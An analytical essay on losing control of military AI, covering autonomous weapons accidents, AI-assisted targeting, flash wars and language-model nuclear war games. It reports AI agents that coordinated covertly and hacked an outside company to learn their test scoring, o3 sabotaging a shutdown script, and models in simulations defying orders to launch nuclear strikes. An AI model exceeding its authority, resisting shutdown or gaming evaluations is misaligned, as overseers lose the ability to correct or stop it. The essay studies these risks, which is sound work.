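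In at least one case, Russia moved to adopt a weapon soon after a report of serious faults. In 2018 a Russian military researcher described trials in Syria of the Uran-9, a remote-controlled armed ground robot. Operators had lost contact with it many times, twice for as long as an hour and a half. Within about a year, Russia announced that its forces were adopting the robot. Its makers said they had fixed the faults, which may be true. Because the Uran-9 depended on remote control, the trials are weak evidence about AI. No public evidence connects the decision to adopt it to an American competitor either. Russia's war in Ukraine has since given it a much stronger reason to field weapons early than any race with the United States.

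### Bombers, missiles and locks

Nuclear weapons have a fuller record, partly because governments could not keep every accident secret. In October 1960 Soviet engineers were preparing the first flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union badly needed because it was behind the United States. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who was in charge, wanted the launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. He let the engineers work on the rocket while it was fuelled, and sat nearby. An engine ignited and killed him and scores of others. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash and admitted the truth only in 1989.

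Rivalry made that missile urgent, but a public holiday probably had more influence on the date. The cover-up is also a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of reported accidents with Chinese and Russian AI.

Motives were similarly mixed in the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. American officials wanted a result before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, waited about an hour and a half for a storm to pass and went ahead on 16 July, the day before the conference opened. Nobody warned the families who lived downwind, and fallout landed on their ranches. Haste played a part in this, but secrecy mattered at least as much, since a warning would have taken very little time.

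The clearest case of rivalry lowering safety came in the 1960s, when the United States kept bombers carrying thermonuclear bombs in the air around the clock so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them on the ground. This exposed the bombs to plane crashes. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and Parker Jones, a safety engineer at a government weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1966 a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland and contaminated the ice.

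The United States kept hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock because of the Soviet threat. It ended these flights soon after the Thule crash, though the Cold War continued for two more decades. The accidents gave officials a reason to stop, and by then the country had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack, so ending the flights sacrificed little deterrence.

The United States began putting locks on its nuclear weapons during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 were shocked at how little prevented allied crews from using American bombs. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm one without a code. Some officers objected that a lock might delay them in a war. Kennedy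 accepted that risk, and the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from the locks.

Protection against accidents spread more slowly. Engineers at Sandia, where Jones worked, developed a much safer electrical design in the years after Thule, but many American warheads still lacked it in 1990. Locks may have spread faster because they give a president control over his own generals, which he wants every day, while a safer circuit only prevents an accident that will probably never happen. American policy on military AI seems to be following the same pattern. Trump has insisted that commanders, not companies, control the systems they use, while most posts in the responsible-AI office have stayed empty.

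## How commanders could lose control of armed AI

A lock keeps people from using a weapon without orders. It does nothing for a commander who has given proper orders to an AI system and then finds it attacking something he wanted to spare. How serious that is depends on how much he has lost control of:

- **One weapon.** A missile battery or a drone attacks the wrong target and nobody stops it in time. This has happened in war and killed people.
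- **An operation.** Many systems act together, or react so quickly, that commanders can't correct or halt the attack as a whole, even if every part works as its makers intended. No public record shows this happening with AI weapons, although a company has lost control of a large group of AI agents during a test.
- **An AI system that acts against correction.** The system gets around an order to stop, or prevents people from switching it off. Researchers have seen this only in tests, and the systems they tested were not weapons.

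Commanders who lose control of one autonomous weapon can lose control of a whole operation if many others run the same software. Scharre (2016) examined the risk of such accidents in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous*, he imagined a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type do the same. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of mistaking an unfamiliar uniform for the enemy's, about ten will make the mistake, but 1,000 drones that share a recognition program with this error may all attack.

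### Reactions faster than people

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of share futures. The program set its selling speed by the trading volume of the previous minute and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to each other within seconds. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch the high-frequency programs traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% within minutes, according to Defense One (2015).

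This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The fund's program sold at the pace its users had set, and the danger came from how the other programs responded.

The Chicago exchange's computers stopped the fall by automatically halting trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had gone through at absurd prices. Regulators also introduced automatic halts, or circuit breakers, for individual shares. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American institute, wants military leaders to learn from the regulators' example.

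Scharre thinks the same could happen in war, with a much worse result. In Foreign Policy (2018) he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading, and the damage from an explosion can't be reversed afterwards the way a trade can be cancelled.

He starts from the automatic air defences that warships already have. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that he expected machine control to expand from this narrow area over several decades. Eventually, thousands of drones on each side might react to each other along a whole front. Commanders would be able to change the drones' general instructions but not intervene during the fighting, like coaches on the sidelines.

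Armies might let machines make combat decisions even if they disliked doing so. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made worse but faster decisions. Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decisions, and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar".

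Suppose that two swarms face each other and one launches a single drone by mistake. If each side answers every launch five seconds later with twice as many drones, the tenth reply will come after 50 seconds and contain 1,024 drones. An officer who needs a minute to understand what is happening will be too late to prevent it.

But a drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover ten kilometres, and a commander can use some of that time to call it back. Swarms also run out of drones. A flash war is therefore most plausible where an attack arrives almost as soon as software has chosen it, as with lasers, cyberattacks or forces a few hundred metres apart. Scharre expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest because it lacks the logistics that slow physical fighting.

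No flash war has happened yet. The long record of autonomous weapons that Horowitz describes is some comfort, but Scharre notes that armed forces have not widely used automatic air defences in conflicts. These defences also target incoming missiles, which can't respond with a bigger attack as a hostile swarm could.

Competition makes this failure much more likely, because a flash war needs two automated sides and each has reason to automate because the other might. Ships would still need automatic defences against fast missiles without a race to build military AI, but defending a ship automatically is very different from counter-attacking automatically.

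That difference suggests a safeguard with a fairly small drawback. A government could let machines shoot down incoming weapons but require a person to order any attack on their launch sites. This would break the loop, because destroying a drone in the air doesn't give the enemy's system a new attack to respond to. The drawback is that the enemy can keep launching while an officer decides.

Militaries could also limit how much a system may fire before a person approves more. If a base's system may launch 20 interceptors without approval and 50 drones arrive at once, at least 30 could get through while an officer decides. Few commanders would accept such a limit without some assurance about the other side's limits.

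Scharre (2026) wrote in March that the Pentagon's AI strategy was right to focus on speed, but that the work of making sure AI can be trusted would need to catch up.

### Approving what the machine proposes

A person with enough time to intervene may still approve whatever the machine suggests, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Psychologists call this automation bias. It usually develops gradually. As the machine keeps being right, people check it less, and their employer may decide that they need less training. They may then miss the machine's mistake in an unusual case.

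In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence missile for much of his career, described what went wrong with it. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder. The Army's first instructions therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was very pleased with the results and then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automation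 in air defence, but he could not persuade the Army to be cautious.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew fired, as their rules allowed in self-defence, and killed both men in the aircraft. Commanders then put their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before each shot, but they left the system in automatic mode.

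This precaution contributed to the next accident. In April, interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked onto a U.S. Navy F-18, and the interceptor hit the plane and killed the pilot. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft.

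An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with "a warm body" at the controls. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automation can reduce human error and still create new types of mistake. Without a machine's help, a person would be very unlikely to fire at a missile that wasn't there and hit an F-18 by accident.

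Both shootdowns are clear cases of losing control of one weapon, and competition had little to do with them. Iraq had nothing like Patriot, and the Army cut training because it was overconfident. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Such flaws can arise without an arms race. Another of the four cases is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. In its own review, the Navy said that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on experienced operators.

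### AI targeting in the Iran war

Patriot crews had seconds to spot a mistake. The Americans who planned the opening attack on Iran in February 2026 reportedly had days, but they had more than 1,000 potential targets to assess and approve.

They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is decision-support software, not a weapon. Its use in targeting was already public. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, notes that in February 2024 an American official said computer vision had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The U.S. military had not said this publicly about individual strikes before.

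The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield in the Iran war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to do it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that people made the final decision on what to attack and when. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) cite Pentagon data showing a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

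On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. The United States has not disputed responsibility. According to press reports, about 120 children were killed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

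The explanation for the strike is less certain, because most of it comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises their account. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military compound. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a Los Angeles Times report that also described the analyst's missed note.

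The officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They said the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Other anonymous sources blamed people, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It reported that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, had helped to generate and rank about 1,000 targets for the first day, but this doesn't show that Claude suggested the school. The Pentagon's findings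 might settle some of this, but in October it planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

It is well established that the United States used AI to help plan the campaign and that an American missile hit the school. It is plausible, but not confirmed, that staff trusted the software too much. Nobody has shown that the school would have been safe without AI. American forces have bombed the wrong building without any help from a language model. In 1999 their aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA relied on outdated maps and databases to find a different building.

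AI may still have made such an error harder to catch. According to the officials, the work of preparing target lists, which could take hours in earlier wars, took minutes with Maven's help. The school also passed five groups of people: intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. That sounds like plenty. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and that each group catches 80% of the errors it sees. If the groups check independently, the expected number of errors that get through is

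10 × 0.2⁵ = 0.0032

or about one error in 300 such campaigns. If all five rely on the same record, they tend to miss the same errors, and in the worst case the expected number is

10 × 0.2 = 2

A sixth reviewer looking at the same record would hardly help. Someone comparing the satellite photographs might have saved the school, but planners may not have time to do this for every target. Software could do some of the checking. After the strike, Palantir added tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

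Minab is weaker evidence of lost control than the Patriot shootdowns. Commanders could have removed the school from the list at any time before launch, or halted the campaign, but they didn't know there was a mistake to correct.

The officials blamed the hurry on an order for an overwhelming first assault and the sudden collapse of negotiations. Competition with Iran in AI doesn't explain it. Targets would get too little review in any war with long target lists and short deadlines, but the wider race can make this worse by putting new models into use before anyone knows their faults. Kane and Chaudhry fear that people will defer too much to articulate models that give precise coordinates. They also warn that soldiers may learn to distrust a badly tested model and stop using it.

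### When the radio link fails

In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the school strike in Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In Ukraine, though, the person in charge often can't review a target at all because the enemy has jammed the connection to the drone.

An ordinary remote-controlled drone may crash or drift away from its target if it loses its radio link. Engineers can let software steer the last stretch of the flight, once an operator has locked on to a target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A rise from 15% to 75% would cut the number of drones needed for each hit from almost seven to about 1.3, which an army short of drones would find very hard to turn down.

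The danger depends on how long a drone flies without human control. At 100 km/h, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. An ambulance could stop beside the target during those seconds, and nobody could call off the attack, but the drone would probably still hit the vehicle its operator chose. If jamming gets worse, the next step is to let the drone search for a target by itself. In 20 minutes at the same speed, it could fly 33 kilometres and pass many vehicles that no person had looked at.

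Ukraine has mostly not taken that step. Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that the tens of thousands of drones at the front were still largely under remote control and did not really cooperate with each other. So more than three years of heavy jamming had not made fully autonomous hunting normal. That is reassuring, though it may partly reflect the limits of the technology. Neither army publishes reliable figures on wrong targets, so outsiders can't tell how often bystanders have died because a drone had no link to its operator.

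Any enemy with good jammers creates pressure to make drones more autonomous, even without an arms race before the war. Competition adds to this pressure, because each improvement in jamming gives the other side another reason to do so. Governments still at peace can foresee this and prepare for it, and Luckey anticipates it when he argues that remote control would fail against China.

Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, often for ten kilometres or more. A jammer can't block a signal inside a cable, so the operator keeps control until the drone hits something. But the drone has to carry the spool, the cable can snag on trees, and the drone can't fly farther than the cable reaches. The method suits small attack drones but wouldn't work for a fighter jet or a large swarm.

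### Agents that exceed their orders

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little help. Developers train agents largely by rewarding results, so an agent may learn to get them in ways its developers would not have allowed. Instructions can forbid methods people have thought of, but an agent with enough skill and access may find others.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The research group METR later sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.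 About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR published their investigations on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out what OpenAI still had not disclosed.

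This was a loss of control over an operation, if a company's test counts as an operation. Hundreds of agents pursued a task far beyond their authority, and the people responsible did not stop them in time. But it is not a clear case of an AI system resisting correction, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them.

Other tests provide some evidence for that third kind of loss. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave AI models some maths problems and warned them that they might have to shut down before finishing. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. It may simply have learned in training that finishing tasks earned more reward than following instructions. The stakes in the test were trivial, but a weapon that learned the same thing would be extremely dangerous.

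The best-known example of a military AI escaping human control never happened, though people still repeat it as fact. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, an American Air Force colonel, told a conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator because he kept stopping it from attacking. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that he had been describing a thought experiment.

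The narrow programs inside most current weapons could not plan a break-in. The risk is greater in cyberwarfare and military planning, where general-purpose agents are more useful. One of Hegseth's seven priority projects, Agent Network, is supposed to develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. If an officer told such an agent to disable an enemy radar without telling it to spare civilian infrastructure, it might attack a power company that also supplies a hospital.

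The problem comes from how developers train agents, so it would exist without any race. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and no enemy was forcing anyone to deploy them. But competition can make the consequences worse if it leads people to give agents more access before they understand them. METR wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That could be longer than the 30 days within which Hegseth wants new models in use.

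The obvious safeguards are to give an agent only the access its task requires, have a separate system watch what it does, and make sure people can cut it off without its cooperation. These safeguards make an agent slower and less capable. An agent that defends a network but needs permission to close a connection might lose to an attacker's agent that can act without permission.

### What the safeguards cost

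Limits on time, area and targets are especially useful because they work without a radio link. Suppose there are two civilian lorries in every square kilometre, and a drone correctly ignores 99% of those it sees. If it finds no real target, it has about a 10% chance of attacking a lorry after searching five square kilometres and a 63% chance after searching 50.

These limits also help enemy vehicles escape. A missile launcher that drives off at 40 km/h leaves a circle with a two-kilometre radius within three minutes. A limit on target types has a similar weakness, because an enemy who learns that the drones attack only tanks will move his troops in lorries. Even so, these are probably the best safeguards for attack drones, since a commander can adjust them to suit the place. He might allow a wide search over open sea and almost none near a town.

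Abort commands have little downside when the link works, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. The officer in the F-18 shootdown could have aborted the interceptor but did not realise in time that he should. An enemy might also learn to imitate the command, so engineers must protect it with codes, much as they did with nuclear weapons.

Human approval is the most flexible safeguard, because a person can notice something that no programmer expected, but it can also limit a weapon's usefulness the most. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force stopped the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took them out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that. The Army later made less restrictive changes, such as teaching crews to question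 the system's identifications, but Hawley still thought their training was too short.

Jamming creates the hardest choice, because commanders have to decide in advance what a weapon should do when it receives no signal. If it stops, an enemy with a good jammer can switch off the whole force, but if it continues, its own commander can't call it back. A sensible compromise is to let it finish an attack on a target that an operator has already chosen, and otherwise make it stop. Ukraine would lose fairly little under this rule while people still choose most of the targets. An army that relied on swarms to hunt for moving missile launchers would lose much of the capability it had bought them for.

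## Whether a loss of control would become a catastrophe

The known failures of control have been small compared with a catastrophe. The Patriot shootdowns killed three airmen, and OpenAI's runaway agents broke into a company's computers. A failure could do far more harm if it started a clash between nuclear powers, misled leaders during a nuclear crisis, or left an AI system in control of so much armed force that nobody could take it back, though in each case several more things would have to go wrong first.

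### An accidental clash

Suppose that an American drone swarm near Taiwan mistakes a Chinese destroyer for a legitimate target and sinks it. Before this could kill millions of people:

1. China's leaders would have to think the attack was deliberate, or feel that they had to answer it anyway.
2. The fighting would have to spread beyond the forces on the spot.
3. Both governments would have to fail to arrange a ceasefire.
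4. One of them would have to use nuclear weapons, and the exchange would have to grow. Otherwise the conventional war would have to last long enough to kill millions, which would probably take months or years.

Distance and limited supplies are strong barriers to escalation early on. Small drones cannot cross the Pacific, and a swarm that has used up its drones has to wait for more. Spreading the war to Shanghai or Los Angeles would take bombers or long-range missiles. At present, people have to order those attacks, and they can also contact the other side directly.

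Something similar has already happened without AI. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan, another nuclear power. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan did not fire back during the two days India took to say publicly that it had been an accident. In May 2025 the two countries fought with missiles and large numbers of drones, and agreed to stop after four days.

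These cases are encouraging, but Pakistan had time to think in 2022 because the countries were at peace and only one missile had arrived. An automatic counter-attack would have removed that time. The barriers also tend to weaken together. If there are four barriers and each independently fails one time in ten, one accident in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one accident in a hundred happens during a bad crisis, when each barrier fails half the time, one in 16 of those crisis accidents gets past all four, and they account for 86% of the total risk. So a long list of accidents that ended well in calm years is weak evidence about what would happen in a tense one.

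### Arms races and war

An arms race could make the tense years more common. Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, tried to measure this in a 1979 article on 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with only three of the other 71 (4%).

This dramatic finding did not fully hold up. Wallace had counted wars by pairs of countries, so each world war appeared many times, as if Germany's war with Britain and its war with Russia were separate pieces of evidence. His index could also give a high score when only one side was arming quickly.

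Paul Diehl, an American political scientist, re-coded the disputes in 1983, merging those that belonged to the same conflict and requiring both sides to be building up. The link between build-ups and war almost vanished. Only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and most of the wars began without one.

From 1997, another American political scientist, Susan Sample, tested how much the different codings mattered. She found that disputes during a mutual build-up were more likely to become wars, even after allowing for some other causes. The effect was much smaller than Wallace's figures suggest, though, and it largely disappeared among great powers after 1945. Nuclear weapons may have made leaders more careful. But there have been too few wars between great powers since then to conclude that arms races have become harmless.

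Even the link before 1945 does not show that races caused wars. Countries that expect to fight buy weapons, and they might have fought without the race. In an imaginary group of 100 pairs of rivals, suppose 30 pairs hate each other. Of these, 80% race and half go to war, whether they race or not. The other 70 pairs are on better terms. Of these, 10% race and 5% go to war, again whether they race or not. Racing has no effect on war in this example, yet 40% of the racing pairs go to war, compared with 9% of the others.

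These studies also cover only disputes that had already begun, so they don't measure whether a build-up deters rivals from starting disputes or provokes new ones.

The First World War shows how hard it is to separate an arms race from other causes of war. Britain and Germany had raced to build battleships, but Germany had largely given up by 1912, and the war began over a murder in the Balkans. The race between the armies on land probably did more harm. Russia was greatly expanding its army, with completion due around 1917, and some German generals wanted to fight before then. Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could create the same motive for preventive war. An arms race can cause a war in this way, but the German generals also feared Russia's railways and growing population, which had little to do with matching German weapons.

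### Petrov's five missiles

A false warning could start a nuclear war without any prior fighting. Sensors or software would have to report an attack that was not happening, the officers on duty would have to pass the report on as real, and all other sources would have to fail to contradict it in time. Then a leader would have to order retaliation before the reported missiles were due to land, and the crews would have to obey.

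The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 stopped at the first of these steps. Just after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were terrible.

Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed an attack, though it could not have detected real missiles until they were closer. He later said he was only about half sure the alarm was false. His judgment worked as a safeguard, but it may not have been what prevented a war, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

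Independent sensors have also helped. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the American warning computers, and in June 1980 a faulty chip made them report missiles that did not exist. Officers checked the displays directly against the satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

Petrov was right to doubt a system that reported itself as reliable, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that a system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, only about 1% of its alarms are real. If the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis, about 91% are real. The same alarm is therefore much more likely to be real when relations are bad. Leaders who overestimate their rival's hostility will also believe alarms that they should doubt.

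AI could help prevent false alarms. Software trained to recognize sunlight on clouds might have spared Petrov the alarm altogether. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could be less prone to the emotions and misperceptions that distort human decisions. But engineers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train such software on, so they would have to use simulations. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that trained systems can behave unpredictably in situations outside their training data, and a nuclear crisis would involve many such situations. Software that combined satellite and radar data into a single score could also hide the disagreement that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

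Garcia expects AI to weaken governments' confidence that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. A government that feared losing its missiles would have less reason to wait for a second sensor to confirm an attack. Her argument is plausible, but she offers no data, and governments publish very little about how their nuclear warning systems use AI. Most nuclear powers have said that people will make the final decision to launch. That would rule out a machine launching weapons by itself, but the people deciding could still depend on a machine for all their information.

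### War games played by language models

An AI adviser could also give bad advice about an accurate warning. Researchers have studied what language models might recommend by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) did this with five models that are now obsolete. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 kinds of action, including trade deals and nuclear attacks. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, but each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 averaged about one nuclear attack per simulation.

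A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, and once explained its choice with "We have it! Let's use it." All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even though disarming was an option that offered some benefits. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and did not claim to have measured the risk of using such models in practice.

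The best-known recent test is a tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players announced what they meant to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

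By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, which would hit cities. Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to full strategic war. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which included surrender.

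Nuclear threats also deterred very little. After one player took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, or 18% if the action had reached the level of tactical use. This suggests that an AI adviser may not recommend backing down when it should.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior sharply. It escalated to tactical use in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate was zero in the open-ended games and 75% in those with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

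The 95% should not be read as a forecast, partly because twenty-one games is a small sample. The player who took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats against cities also counted for less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. In one scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched a nuclear strike there may only have been following the hint. Payne also counts two levels of threat as tactical use, so the true rate of use may be a little lower.

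Some accounts of the tournament have added to the confusion. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, from King's College London, gives the same percentage for nuclear signalling, a much milder act than tactical nuclear use. Payne's figures for tactical use and for signalling by both sides happen to be equal. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports that the models exceeded their own intentions in 86% of the games, but the game imposed those escalations at random.

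*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The team wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%.

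Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what each study counts. A game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions, and it counted toward the 95% if it included even one nuclear strike. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a strike, 47% of the games would include at least one. The rewards for aggression could account for much of the rest of the gap.

A third test rewarded a nuclear strike more strongly. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in which launching at a defenceless country guaranteed victory and nobody could retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent told it to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%.

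All three recent studies included GPT-5.2, so it is possible to compare one model's behaviour across them:

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |

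The first two rows use Payne's broad definition of use. Even so, a model whose rate of nuclear use ranges from under 2% to 100% has no single rate to put into a forecast. The companies have also released successors to all of Payne's models.

That instability is a reason for caution, because a president who asked once would not know whether a second run would give different advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the advice was for North Korea and 10% when it was for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

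None of these three studies asked people the same questions it asked the models. An earlier game about a conflict between the United States and China did, and Jensen and colleagues report that language models could be more aggressive than the national-security experts who played it. That game had no nuclear options, so it provides no direct evidence about nuclear use.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a more worrying result from 2025, in which models sometimes went against a supervisor's orders and launched a simulated nuclear strike. A model could launch a real strike only if somebody had connected it to the weapons.

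Nobody has explained where the escalation comes from. The models may have learned it from decades of writing about how crises escalate, or they may be trying to win a game. League and Dawson, two war-gamers who gave AI players control of two nuclear-armed countries, answer the title question of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) with "We Don't Know." The umpire could also contribute to the escalation. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, another language model described the results of each day's actions, so it helped shape the crisis that the players were reacting to. In *Position* (2026), Matlin argues that war games with language models should not inform policy or crisis response until someone has made a safety case that others can check. He would use the games to look for faults in AI advisers. That seems right, because a test can find a dangerous fault without showing how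 often it would matter.

The danger depends on whether leaders would follow an AI's advice. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear-policy researcher at Princeton, as saying that major powers already use AI in war games, but that it is uncertain how far they use it in real military decisions. He thinks very short deadlines would give planners stronger reasons to rely on it. If real systems behaved as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games, their advice could also be most dangerous under those deadlines.

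### An armed AI that nobody can stop

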